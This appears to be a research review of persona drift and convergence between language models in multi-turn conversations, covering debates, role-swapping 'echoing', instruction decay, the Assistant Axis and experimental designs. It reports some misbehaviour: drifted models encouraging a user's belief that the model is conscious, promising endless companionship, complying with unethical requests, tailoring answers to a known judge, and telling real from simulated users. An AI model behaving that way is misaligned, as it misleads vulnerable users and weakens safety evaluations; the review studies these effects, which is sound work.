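The clearest sign of convergence would be a model acquiring a habit that it shows neither at the start of a debate nor when debating a copy of itself (self-play). Ko and Geiping looked for this by having a judge model rate every message for several traits. For each model, they then calculated how much its partners' ratings rose or fell from those partners' ratings in self-play. In the table, the first number in each cell is the model's own average in self-play, and the second is the average change in its partners. Agreement is rated from −1 to 1, and the other traits from 0 to 1.

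| Model | Comments on the conversation | Agreement | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.35, +0.15 | 0.36, −0.08 | 0.28, −0.04 |
| Nemotron | 0.12, +0.04 | 0.88, +0.17 | 0.35, −0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.12, 0.00 | 0.62, −0.11 | 0.48, +0.10 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.08, +0.02 | 0.70, +0.04 | 0.52, +0.12 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.07, +0.03 | 0.19, −0.28 | 0.25, −0.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06, 0.00 | 0.81, +0.06 | 0.52, +0.08 |

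The strongest evidence of convergence is that the other models commented more on the conversation itself when their partner was Claude Haiku. In the opening turns, such comments made up only 1 to 4 per cent of these models' arguments, and the figure stayed low for most of them when each talked to a copy of itself. A partner that merely failed to strengthen their other habits would not have raised the figure, so they probably picked up this habit from Claude Haiku.

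In one debate about banning phones in schools, Claude Haiku pointed out that the two models had stopped arguing and were reinforcing a consensus. Gemini Flash Lite called this a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too. It later accepted Claude Haiku's account of how the exchange had gone. In other debates, Claude Haiku's partners also began to use more bold type, mention that they were AI systems and talk about ending the conversation.

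The other two traits are harder to interpret. Models that agree a lot generally had partners who agreed more, but a speaker who argues with everything also gives its partner less to agree with. Flattery spread most from the three models that flattered most in self-play. But all six models flattered about equally in the opening turns, with ratings between 0.34 and 0.40, and in self-play three then flattered more as the debate went on while the other three flattered less. If Gemini Flash Lite raises Claude Haiku's flattery above its self-play level, Claude Haiku could be copying its partner or just staying at the level it started with.

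Qwen's appreciative style also spread to Gemini in one pairing, so Claude Haiku isn't the stronger influence on every trait. This is a reason to report traits separately rather than give each model a single malleability score. A programmer probably won't mind if an assistant starts using bold type, but may mind if it starts agreeing with everything.

### Opinions did not always follow

After each turn, the models rated their agreement with six statements about the topic from 1 to 5. Their opinions followed different patterns. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards the middle whether they had to support or oppose the proposal. GPT sometimes switched from opposing it to supporting it, while Grok remained strongly supportive. Ko and Geiping observe that Grok's messages could come to resemble its partner's while the two models' opinions stayed far apart.

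A model that moves to the middle may be compromising with its partner, or it may be giving up its assigned side. Because the models argue for opposite sides, a supporter that gives up its role moves towards the opposer even if the opposer's arguments have no effect. When the models had no assigned side, each settled at its own level of support, with Grok higher than the others and Claude Haiku a little below the middle. Comparing each model's final opinion with both that level and the partner's opinion would help to distinguish the two explanations.

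The tone of the debates also became friendlier. Between the first three turns and the last three, the average agreement rating rose from 0.28 to 0.69, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16 to 6 per cent. If both models would become friendlier regardless of their partner, they can end up sounding alike without either adapting to the other.

### The same persona with different partners

The debaters had no assigned characters, but Luo and Laban tested pairings of models with personas. In their SPASM dialogues, a "client" model plays a person with a problem, such as a worried young worker planning a pension, and a "responder" model replies casually as a peer. They used GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in both roles, making nine pairings, and generated ten conversations per persona in each pairing.

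To see how recognisable the personas were, they embedded the client's side of each conversation and found the most similar embedding from another conversation. The first number in each cell below is how often the two clients had the same persona. In a separate test, people read 50 conversations per pairing and looked for "echoing", in which a speaker slips into its partner's role. For example, a client who came for financial advice might start telling the responder to make a budget. The second number is how often echoing happened.

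| Client | With GPT-4o mini | With DeepSeek | With Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96%, 82% | 50%, 63% | 82%, 57% |
| DeepSeek | 99%, 12% | 92%, 41% | 92%, 24% |
| Qwen | 98%, 9% | 93%, 33% | 98%, 19% |

GPT-4o mini's personas were easy to recognise when it talked to its own copy, but only half as easy when it talked to DeepSeek. Luo and Laban conclude that the responder affects how the conversations cluster more than the client does, and their figures support this. They also conclude that a persona comes out more consistently when both speakers are the same model, but this is true only of GPT-4o mini. When DeepSeek played a given persona, its conversations were more alike with GPT-4o mini (average distance 0.08) than with its own copy (0.18). The same was true of Qwen (0.09 and 0.16). All three models seem to express a persona more consistently when their partner is GPT-4o mini.

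None of this shows that the clients converged on the responders, because the embeddings covered only the clients' words. The distance between personas stayed at about 0.5 in all nine pairings, whereas we might expect it to shrink if DeepSeek had drawn every client towards its own style. Conversations with the same persona became more varied when the partner was DeepSeek, perhaps because its replies took the conversations in more directions.

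Echoing looks more like convergence, since the client starts to act like its partner. But it depended heavily on the client, and GPT-4o mini echoed in most conversations with every partner. Echoing also disappeared from all nine pairings when Luo and Laban relabelled the speakers in the transcript, which suggests that the models were confused about their roles. Luo and Laban reported their main drift score only for pairs of the same model, so it can't show whether a different partner changes the drift.

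### Can a model recognise its partner?

People converge partly towards how they expect a partner to talk. A model might do the same if it could tell which model it was talking to, and it might behave differently with its own copy if it recognised itself. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify another model from its writing. They showed models a text by another model and asked them to choose its family from five, including GPT and Claude, or to answer that they couldn't tell.

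The models did best on texts from their own family, and many identified more than 90 per cent of them. However, their F1 scores, which also penalise wrong guesses, were low. On solutions to maths problems, GPT models scored 0.37 out of 1 for recognising their own family. A model that attributed every text to its own family would identify all of its family's texts and still score about 0.33 if the five families were equally common. The high success rate may therefore mostly reflect how often the models guessed "GPT".

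In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a text. The models were right 10 to 11 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7 per cent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40 per cent of the texts. Six of the ten never named themselves, and GPT-4.1 always did.

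A conversation offers more clues about a model's family than a single text. Choi, Yang and colleagues also told models to chat with a partner for up to three turns and work out its family without asking. Most models did better with more turns, but GPT and Claude models did not consistently improve. An ordinary debater or chatbot has no such instruction, and so no reason to look for clues.

Models do adjust when someone tells them who the partner is. In another of the team's experiments, a model explained maths problems to a second model that had to solve them. When the explainer was told the solver's name, its explanations were more detailed and some weaker solvers became up to 10 per cent more accurate. Models that were told which model would judge their answers also tended to write answers that the judge preferred. This is accommodation without convergence, since a detailed explanation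 for a weak solver doesn't resemble anything the solver wrote.

Ko and Geiping's models had no such information, so recognition probably explains little of what they did. The messages alone can be enough for a model to pick up a partner's habit of commenting on the conversation, much as people reuse a sentence structure they have just heard.

Whether a model recognises a simulated user may matter more with newer models. In an experiment that *Section 7* summarises, Claude models wrote imitations of users' messages and then judged which transcripts contained real users. Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than chance, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.19 above chance and Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above it. A model that recognises a simulated user may treat it differently from a person. To find out, researchers would need to compare how much the model converges on real and simulated users who write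 in the same style.

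## What else could push a model in its partner's direction?

A model can also become more like its partner without convergence, through a return to the assistant default, instruction decay or the subject of conversation. There is good evidence that models return to the default and that the subject affects their persona. The evidence for instruction decay is weaker, because the measures that slow it would also help a model resist its partner.

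### Returning to the assistant default

Post-training reinforces the manner of a helpful assistant over a great many replies, while a persona prompt may be only a paragraph long. Ko and Geiping describe a view that a model talking without a human partner settles into whatever manner its training reinforced most.

The best evidence comes from Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*. They had seven models play eight fictional characters and answer more than 100 user messages per conversation. They chose the messages in advance and used the same ones for every model and character, so the user could not react to anything the model wrote. They then cut each conversation off at various points and asked the model test questions. They also ran the same procedure without a persona to see the models' default behavior.

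All the measures of how well the models stayed in character fell as the conversations grew longer. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the characters' traits and towards those of the same models without a persona. Models in character at first refused harmful requests less often than the default did, but the gap later narrowed. The researchers also used a program that finds words and phrases typical of one set of texts but not another. By the last round, it found 41 per cent fewer differences between the replies with and without a persona.

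Convergence on the user could explain some of this. If the models with and without a persona both became more like the same user, they would also become more like each other. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tracked phrases that were typical of the default before any conversation, such as "As an AI". These became more common over time, and a user asking for a shortbread recipe is unlikely to have used them. So the models seem to have returned to their default. Larger models kept their personas better, but even the largest lost some of theirs.

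Newer models also tend to revert to an assistant's voice. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play eight kinds of customer, such as anxious or frustrated ones. When the prompt described the customers with adjectives and example phrases, a program that compared the models' writing could barely distinguish one kind from another.

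Six of the models did better with a prompt that specified how often to hedge, ask questions or write in capitals. It also included a block of rules, some of which were meant to stop the model from behaving like an assistant. When the researchers removed the block for GPT-5 mini, the score for telling the customers apart fell from 0.65 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. They conclude that without such rules, the model falls back on its helpful-assistant voice.

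But the customers were talking to customer-service agents, which sound much like assistants, so the customers may have been copying their partners. Konnelly and colleagues also scored whole conversations and did not compare early messages with late ones, so the customers may have sounded like assistants from the start.

### Customers who start selling

The same ambiguity affects *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of models that take on their partner's role. The study had one model buy something from another, such as a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. A hotel customer might want to pay at most $150 a night, while the hotel's agent earned points for charging more. A judge model then checked each completed conversation for echoing by either agent, the same slip into the partner's role as in the SPASM dialogues.

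In one conversation, a customer gave its name as John Smith and booked a room. The hotel confirmed the booking. The customer then confirmed it again to "Mr. Smith", said the hotel looked forward to welcoming him, and asked if it could help with anything else.

The study paired 22 customer models (some the same model with different reasoning settings) with three seller models, giving 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. Echoing occurred in 5 to 70 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and what it was buying, and began at turn 7.6 on average. Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 37.7 per cent for those that didn't. Telling the customer that it was not responsible for the hotel's success helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations whatever the prompt.

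These rates depend on which model is the judge. Four judge models gave echoing rates ranging from 28 to 46 per cent on the same sample of conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues used the most conservative of the four for their main results, so echoing may be more common than they report.

Customers took on the seller's role more often than sellers took on the customer's. The researchers suggest that this is because post-training teaches models to serve customers and seldom to be one. A seller answers questions, suggests options and offers further help, much as an assistant does. A customer that starts to sound like a seller could therefore be copying its partner or returning to its default. The two explanations make different predictions only for other pairings:

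| Tested model | Partner | If it returns to the default | If it converges on its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Seller | Starts selling | Starts selling |
| Seller | Customer | Keeps selling | Starts buying |
| Customer | Customer | Starts selling | Keeps buying |

Sellers took on their partner's role less often, which favours a return to the default as the explanation. The seller models were not simply better at staying in role, since GPT-4o was one of them and it echoed in 58 per cent of car sales when it played the customer. But the judge could name only one speaker per conversation, so it might not have counted a seller who began to act like a customer after the customer had started selling.

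Comparing the three seller models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would test whether the customer's behaviour depends on which model it is talking to. If customers echoed much more with one seller than with another, something in that seller's messages would have to be causing the difference, and a return to the default could not be the whole explanation. The rates above are averages over all three sellers, so they can't be used for this comparison. Even equal rates wouldn't rule out convergence, because all three models were playing sellers and may have given customers much the same behaviour to copy.

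The researchers used three models as the seller but never changed the seller's role, so their results don't show whether a customer would also move towards a partner that sounds nothing like an assistant. They call for experiments that vary both roles. Having two customers haggle over a second-hand car would be a useful test, because a customer that began to offer discounts and further help could not have picked this up from its partner.

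Shekkizhar and colleagues also had models play a doctor and a patient. Only a few models echoed, at rates of 2 per cent for GPT-5, 15 to 18 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 30 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. One model playing the patient began to interpret its own blood sugar readings and told the doctor that "your diabetes" might be poorly controlled. Neither explanation easily accounts for the low rates. A doctor explains and advises as an assistant does, and gives the patient as clear an example to copy as a seller gives a customer. The researchers suggest that the doctor's greater authority helps to keep the roles apart.

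Role confusion could also produce echoing. A chat model normally receives messages from a user it is supposed to help, and it may treat a hotel agent's messages the same way. In one case, the model playing the customer referred to "the user" in its written reasoning and planned to be polite and professional. Such reasoning is weak evidence, because Shekkizhar and colleagues found that it often seemed to justify a decision the model had already made.

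The SPASM dialogues provide better evidence for role confusion, since relabelling the speakers as "self" and "partner" eliminated echoing in them. The new labels also reduced, but did not eliminate, the drift in what the clients said about their worries and emotions. For DeepSeek, Luo and Laban found no reliable change in what the clients said about their motivation. So role confusion may explain why models swap roles while leaving much of their drift unexplained.

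Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced echoing to below 10 per cent in GPT and Claude Sonnet models by making both agents state their role in every reply. They did not test this on the Gemini 2.5 models, which included the one that echoed most. The result doesn't identify the cause, because a model that has just written that it is a customer should be less likely to copy its partner, revert to its default or confuse who is speaking. It has also repeated part of its instructions.

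### Instructions that lose their hold

The idea that a model gradually gives its instructions less weight goes back to Li and colleagues. As a model writes, it gives a weight to every earlier token in the transcript, a token being a word or part of a word. The weights add up to 1, and a higher weight gives a token more influence on what the model writes next. Li and colleagues added up the weights on the system prompt:

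$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{system prompt}} \alpha_{t,i}$$

Here $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the transcript is $t$ tokens long, so $\pi(t)$ is the prompt's share of the model's attention. If all tokens had equal weight, a 100-token prompt would have a 10 per cent share in a transcript of 1,000 tokens and 5 per cent in one of 2,000.

The share actually stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply and fell sharply between replies, after the partner had spoken. Length alone can't explain this, since the model's own words also make the transcript longer. Li and colleagues explain it with a simplified mathematical model in which the tokens a language model generates stay within the range of what the prompt already contains, while a partner can introduce something new. If this is right, a partner can weaken the instructions' influence without the model converging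 on the partner. For example, a partner who switches to another language might weaken it more than one who keeps to the same words.

The evidence that falling attention causes drift is limited. Li and colleagues measured drift in Llama 2 70B but attention in the much smaller Llama 2 7B. They show attention over twelve conversations for only one of that model's many attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights. They acknowledge having shown only that drift and falling attention occur together.

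They also tried to reduce drift by raising the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. When $k$ is 0.5, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent. The model then followed its instructions better but did worse on a test of general knowledge. Giving the instructions more weight should help a model resist any competing influence, including its partner's style, so the improvement doesn't show that falling attention caused the drift.

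Li and colleagues also found that the tested copy gradually began to follow its partner's instructions as well as neglecting its own. Forgetting an instruction to reply in French would not by itself make a model joyful like its partner, but returning to its default behavior might, since chat models tend to be cheerful. Ruling this out would require separate results for partners whose instructions are unlike the default, such as those told to speak a foreign language, but they report only an average over all pairs.

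They also removed the partner's system prompt, and concluded that the partner's instructions did not cause the tested copy to drift. But without a prompt, the partner was Llama in its default assistant persona. The tested copy would therefore behave in much the same way whether it forgot its instructions, returned to its default or converged on this partner.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that experiments with two models, such as this one, mix the effect of a conversation's length with the models' effect on each other. In their own experiment, personas faded faster when the user set practical tasks than when the user interviewed the character about its life. The difference remained after they accounted for the number of tokens, so length can't be the only cause.

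Timing is also weak evidence for instruction decay. Shekkizhar and colleagues think the late start of echoing may be a sign of it. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so a customer that started echoing at turn 7.6 was usually near the end of the deal, when somebody has to confirm the purchase and say goodbye. The seller normally does this. The stage of the sale may therefore matter more than the number of turns.

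If the instructions are losing influence, repeating them should reduce the drift. Leins and colleagues tested this on their simulated students with ADHD. At several points in the conversation, they sent the student a message that the friend couldn't see. The message was a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, the complete persona prompt, or a new instruction about particular symptoms. Another model wrote the new instructions by comparing the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start. Each group's average symptom score started between 26 and 28.

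| Message to the student | Reduction in the rate of decline after turn 8 | Score at turn 28 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.6 |
| Short reminder | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Complete persona prompt | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Instruction about particular symptoms | 87% | 18.9 |

Repeating the persona prompt worked mainly for a short time. When the researchers repeated it on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over the four turns after each repetition, and fell by 5.2 points over four turns without one. The second figure includes the steep fall at the start, before any repetition. The pattern fits the idea that recent instructions influence the model more.

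Repeating the complete persona prompt didn't bring the score back to its original level, though we might expect it to if fading instructions were the only cause. But each reminder was available for only one reply, and the judges rated the student's replies two at a time, so half of the replies they rated were written without a fresh reminder. The experiment therefore can't show how well a permanent reminder would work.

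Leins and colleagues take the success of the more specific instructions as a sign that a model may remember its persona but fail to act on it in a given situation. However, these instructions were based on the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so they may have improved the score more than the portrayal. They may also have counteracted convergence, because a student who has just been told to fidget or interrupt is less likely to imitate a calm listener.

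Changes in behavior that the persona prompt doesn't cover would be more informative. For example, the student's prompt did not mention reply length. If replies became shorter with this terse friend and longer with a talkative one, instruction decay would not explain the difference.

### The subject of conversation

A model with no system prompt can still drift, as Lu and colleagues found with the Assistant Axis. To construct the axis, they wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant. Each model answered 240 questions in every role, and a judge model checked whether it had really played the part. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the accepted answers. They also averaged its activations while it answered the same questions as itself. The axis is the difference between the two:

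$$\text{Assistant Axis} = \text{average as itself} - \text{average over all roles}$$

Higher values on the axis are more assistant-like. To check that the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues shifted the activations away from the assistant end. Qwen 3 32B, which they had told to act as a debugger, then introduced itself as Alex Carter, a programmer with more than ten years of experience. Without the shift, it gave its name as Qwen.

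The researchers next had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B talk to simulated users, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

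Neither of the other two causes explains this result. The models had no system prompt, so no opening instruction could decay, and they moved away from the assistant default instead of returning to it. The remaining possible causes are the subject of the conversation and the user.

Lu and colleagues also examined which messages came before the most and least assistant-like replies. Requests for a checklist, technical questions and editing tasks kept the model near the assistant end. The model moved away from that end when users confided in it, pressed it to reflect on its nature or asked it to describe its experiences. Requests to write in a particular voice had the same effect, even though conversations about writing caused little drift on average. The specific request therefore seems to matter more than the broad subject.

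The embedding of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on its previous position.

The gap between these figures may partly reflect differences between topics. Suppose replies about code always score about 80 and replies about grief about 40, with small random variations. A message that mentions a funeral would then predict the reply's score very well, but not whether that score will be slightly higher or lower than the last. Since the researchers analysed messages on all four topics together, much of the 53 to 77 per cent could come from differences between topics rather than the wording of each message.

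If the latest message largely determines the model's position, gradual drift may just reflect a gradual change in what the user writes. People who talk about their problems often reveal more as they go on. A model that responded to each message in the same way throughout such a conversation would still appear to drift.

The topic of conversation can also return a model to its default. In one conversation, the user's first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how an amateur investor should do research. Qwen moved back towards the assistant end, and when the user asked how to obtain a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated attempts. This may also be why Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas faded faster during practical tasks, since people usually ask an assistant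 for things like recipes and travel plans.

### When the subject determines the partner

The subject and the partner are hard to separate because some subjects involve a particular kind of partner. In Lu and colleagues' therapy-like conversations, the simulated users were working through emotional problems, while those in the coding conversations wanted help with software. Three different models played the users, but all three played the same kinds of people. A message's embedding doesn't separate the two either, because it reflects both what the user is talking about and how upset the user sounds.

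The other studies have similar problems. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared interviews with practical tasks, but GPT-4o had written the interview questions and people had written the tasks, so the style of the messages changed along with the subject. GPT-4o's rate of echoing was 58 per cent for cars, 25 per cent for hotel rooms and 17 per cent for industrial supplies. The goods could explain these differences, but so could the different ways that car dealers, hotel staff and industrial suppliers talk. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the measure of partnerward pull controls for the general topic but not for the particular point that two debaters end up discussing.

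The persona a model drifts into can help distinguish the effect of a conversation's subject from convergence. In one of Lu and colleagues' example conversations, a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience became more and more isolated, and Qwen promised to be with the user forever. Qwen had moved far from the assistant end, but it was responding to the user without converging on them, because it sounded like a devoted companion and not like a frightened person.

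In another conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen was cautious at first but later told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real". Here the model did move towards its partner's opinion. Yet a graph of the Assistant Axis would show much the same steady movement away from the assistant end in both conversations.

Lu and colleagues replayed the second conversation with the same user messages but kept the model's activations from moving too far from the assistant end. This time Qwen remained cautious and did not encourage the user's beliefs. So the user's messages alone were not enough to produce agreement, and a model may be easier to persuade once it has left its default persona. One example can't establish this, but it suggests that convergence and other kinds of drift may reinforce each other.

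An experiment can assign the subject and the partner's manner separately, such as by having a calm person talk about grief and a distraught one ask about code. In ordinary conversations, though, the partner often chooses the subject. Suppose a programmer who has been asking about a bug mentions that her marriage is ending, and the model begins to sound like a confidant. She caused the change, but the model has not become more like her. Comparing only replies on the same subject would exclude this change, which is right for measuring convergence but would underestimate how much of the drift the partner caused.

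## How can an experiment separate the partner's influence from drift?

An experimenter can separate the partner's influence from other causes of persona drift by pairing the same model with partners who differ in a known way and comparing its persona at the end of each conversation. The partner's behaviour is hard to control, because most simulated partners react to what the model writes.

### The model alone

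The simplest control is to have the model work without a partner for as long as the conversation would last. In Frisch and Giulianelli's study, the agents that wrote their stories alone served as this control. A simulated student who normally tells a friend about the school day could write diary entries of the same length instead.

Suppose the student's warmth starts at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and falls to 58 over the diary entries, but to 50 in conversation with a friend. The diary shows that 2 of the 10 points lost in conversation can be explained without a partner. The other 8 could come from convergence, but they could also come from the conversation's different subject matter or from the model confusing itself with the second speaker.

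Filler text can match a real conversation in length and number of turns. Ding and colleagues also tested a model after real coding sessions with their contents shuffled, and after sessions unrelated to the one under study. Both changed the model's manner about as much as the original session did, while meaningless text did not. So the model seems to respond to real coding work in general rather than to a particular user. But people debugging code may all write in much the same way, in which case swapping one session for another would hardly change the partner's writing style.

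### Partners on both sides of the baseline

The next step is to use one partner below the model's starting point and one above it. Suppose the model starts at 60 for warmth again. After 20 turns it is at 50 with a partner at 30, and at 66 with a partner at 90. The partners differ by 60 points and the results by 16, so the slope is

$$\frac{66 - 50}{90 - 30} = \frac{16}{60} \approx 0.27$$

A partner at 60, the model's own starting point, would give it nothing to converge on. Such a partner is 30 points above the cold one, so we would expect the model to end at

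$$50 + 30 \times \frac{16}{60} = 58$$

The model would therefore have lost 2 points with a partner just as warm as itself. The fall of 10 points with the cold partner splits into these 2 points and 8 points of partner influence:

| Partner's warmth | Model after 20 turns | Change that doesn't depend on the partner | Partner's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | −2 | −8 |
| 60 (estimated) | 58 | −2 | 0 |
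| 90 | 66 | −2 | +8 |

A researcher who used only the warm partner would see a rise of 6 points and miss the fading altogether.

Partnerward pull can be positive even when the partner has no effect, because its formula uses the model's self-play endpoint twice. The slope avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the partners' levels and the model's two results come from separate conversations. If the partner has no effect, the slope will average zero, and random variation will make it positive about as often as negative.

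Random variation still limits what the experiment can show. Suppose the averages of 50 and 66 each have a standard error of 2 points. Even if the baseline of 60 is exact, the estimates of 2 points for fading and 8 points for the partner's influence each have a standard error of about 1.4. The experimenter could be confident that the partner had an influence, but not that the persona faded at all.

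The calculation also assumes that the partner's influence is linear, so that each extra point of partner warmth has the same effect anywhere on the scale. This may well be false. Kou and colleagues, for example, found that one model matched a formal style much more than a casual one. If models also follow warm partners more readily than cold ones, a partner at 60 might leave the model at 54 instead of 58. The persona would then have lost 6 points by itself, and the cold partner would account for only 4 of the 10 points. An experiment can test this by including a partner at 60 and measuring the model's warmth.

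The experiment also assumes that the partners differ only in warmth, but a model told to be cold may also write shorter messages or change the subject. The partners must also keep to their assigned levels. If the warm partner cools to 80 while talking to the model, the partners are no longer 60 points apart and the slope comes out too low. Finally, a partner at 60 may affect the model in ways unrelated to warmth, such as by making it follow its instructions less closely. This is less of a concern if the model also ends at 58 when it writes alone.

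### Every persona with every partner

A slope from one persona doesn't show why the remaining 2 points disappeared. The persona may be returning to the assistant default, or the model may be getting colder whatever its persona. To tell these apart, the experiment needs personas both warmer and colder than the default, each paired with every partner (a crossed design).

Suppose the assistant default is at 60, one persona starts at 80 and another at 40. The last two columns show where each would end if it moved a quarter of the way to the default, or a quarter of the way to its partner:

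| Persona starts at | Partner | Returns to the default | Converges on the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 75 | 65 |
| 80 | 100 | 75 | 85 |
| 40 | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| 40 | 100 | 45 | 55 |

The difference between partners is zero if the personas return to the default and 20 points if they converge on their partners. But averaging over the partners would give 75 for the warm persona and 45 for the cold one in either case, because the partners' average warmth happens to equal the default. Moving towards the average partner therefore looks the same as returning to the default. The partners' average could easily match the default in practice if the partners are themselves chat models.

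A crossed design can also show whether a result belongs to the model, to the partner or to the combination. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses a simple equation for a related problem, in which model A handles the early turns of a task and model B takes over:

$$\hat\Delta_{A \to B} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B$$

Here $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted change in model B's performance compared with doing the whole task itself, $\mu$ is the average change, $\alpha_A$ is the effect of A's earlier turns, and $\beta_B$ is how well B handles another model's turns. The study measured performance on question answering and instruction following, but the same equation could describe persona drift, with $\alpha$ for the partner's influence and $\beta$ for the model's susceptibility. A large gap between the predicted and actual change means that there is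 an effect specific to that pair, which $\alpha_A$ and $\beta_B$ don't capture.

In Luo and Laban's nine pairings, GPT-4o mini echoed its own copy more often than its average rates as client and responder would suggest. It echoed in 67.3 per cent of conversations on average when it played the client. When it was the responder, clients of all three models echoed in 34.3 per cent of conversations, against an overall average of 37.8 per cent. If the two effects simply added up, GPT-4o mini would echo its own copy in 67.3 + 34.3 − 37.8, or about 64 per cent, of conversations, but it did so in 82 per cent. With 50 conversations per pairing, chance could account for a few points of the difference but probably not for all 18.

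The other two clients echoed less with GPT-4o mini than with any other responder, so an experimenter who tested GPT-4o mini only with its own copy would be badly misled about how it affects its partners.

### A change of partner

Replacing the partner midway through a conversation tests whether the first partner's influence remains after the switch. Suppose the conversations continue for another 20 turns, and the model loses 2 more points with each partner, ending at 48 with the cold one and 64 with the warm one. In a third set of conversations, the warm partner replaces the cold one after turn 20.

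If only the current partner matters, the model should end at 64. If the first partner's influence persists in full and the second has none, it should end at 48. At 60, a quarter of the first partner's influence would remain:

$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{64 - 60}{64 - 48} = 0.25$$

The experimenter should also make the opposite change, from warm to cold, because a model may warm up more easily than it cools down. As another control, the experimenter can replace the cold partner with an equally cold one. If the model's warmth still jumps, it is reacting to the interruption and not to the new partner's manner.

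The timing of the measurement after the change matters. A model that converges in its first reply, as GPT-4o seems to, would show most of the effect at once. One that converges slowly might still be converging at turn 40, so the carry-over would look larger then than after a longer conversation.

Part of the carry-over may come from the transcript, which still contains the first partner's messages and the model's replies to them after that partner has gone. People also remember earlier conversations, but they don't normally reread every word before they answer someone new.

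### The final probe

A final probe repeats the questions the model answered before the conversation, this time without the partner. The most thorough version also removes the conversation transcript, after which an ordinary chat model's warmth should return to 60. If it doesn't, either the measurement is unreliable or the provider has changed the model. The test can be more informative for a system that keeps memories between conversations, since any change that remains must have come through those memories.

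A neutral partner can ask the questions while the transcript stays in place. Suppose the model's warmth is 50 after it talks to the cold partner. If its warmth rises to 58 when it answers a neutral partner whose warmth is 60, the cold partner's latest message caused nearly all of the 8-point difference. If its warmth stays at 50, something earlier in the transcript is keeping it there.

The experimenter can then test whether the model is responding to the partner's messages or to its own earlier replies by copying the transcript, rewriting the cold partner's messages in a neutral tone and leaving the model's replies alone. A model that remains cold is probably continuing in the style of its earlier replies. That would fit Blevins and colleagues' finding that a model's first line resembled the earlier turns on its own side of the conversation more than the partner's. The partner would still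 be the original cause of the coldness, but the model would no longer be responding to the partner directly.

Coding agents already remove part of the conversation when a session becomes too long, replacing much of it with a summary. This is called compaction. Ding and colleagues compared a model's manner before and after 169 compactions and found an average change of only 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This suggests that a summary can preserve drift, though there was little drift to preserve. The average difference from filler text was 0.165 points, and the five judge models disagreed on its sign.

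The probe itself can reset the persona. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant without preferences and showed it how to format an answer. Scores rose almost to the maximum for nearly every model, including those that had hardly drifted. A neutral partner who announces a fresh start could have a similar effect, so the probe should use the same words in every condition, including the one without a partner.

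### Partners that react to the model

All these comparisons assume that the experimenter controls the partner, but giving a simulated user the same instructions doesn't ensure that it writes the same messages. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a test of whether chatbots help or harm their users, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play the user in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns with ten models. The simulated user had the same instructions and settings for every model, but adapted its messages to each model's replies.

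In one conversation, the user asked GPT-5.6 Terra whether to leave a stable job for one in another city. The model offered a way of weighing the two jobs. The user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, and the model wrote, "Turn down this offer." A model that had recommended one of the jobs straight away would probably not have frustrated the user. The models' own replies were therefore partly responsible for differences in how their partners behaved, even though the scenario was the same.

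The simulated user's instructions made this more likely, because they told it to persist and change tactics when a model deflected a request. A model that kept deflecting would face more tactics than one that gave in. This suits ImpactBench's purpose of finding harmful behaviour, but in a drift test it would give the most stable models the most changeable partners.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues reduced the variation with "anchors", which are actions the user must take at a set turn. For example, a student choosing between two courses might have to mention at turn three that enrolment is about to close. When the same conversation was repeated, pairs of runs differed in whether the user had covered a planned objective 18.9 per cent of the time without anchors and 6.1 per cent with them. But a user can mention the deadline politely or angrily, so anchors keep the events of a conversation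 similar without fixing the user's tone.

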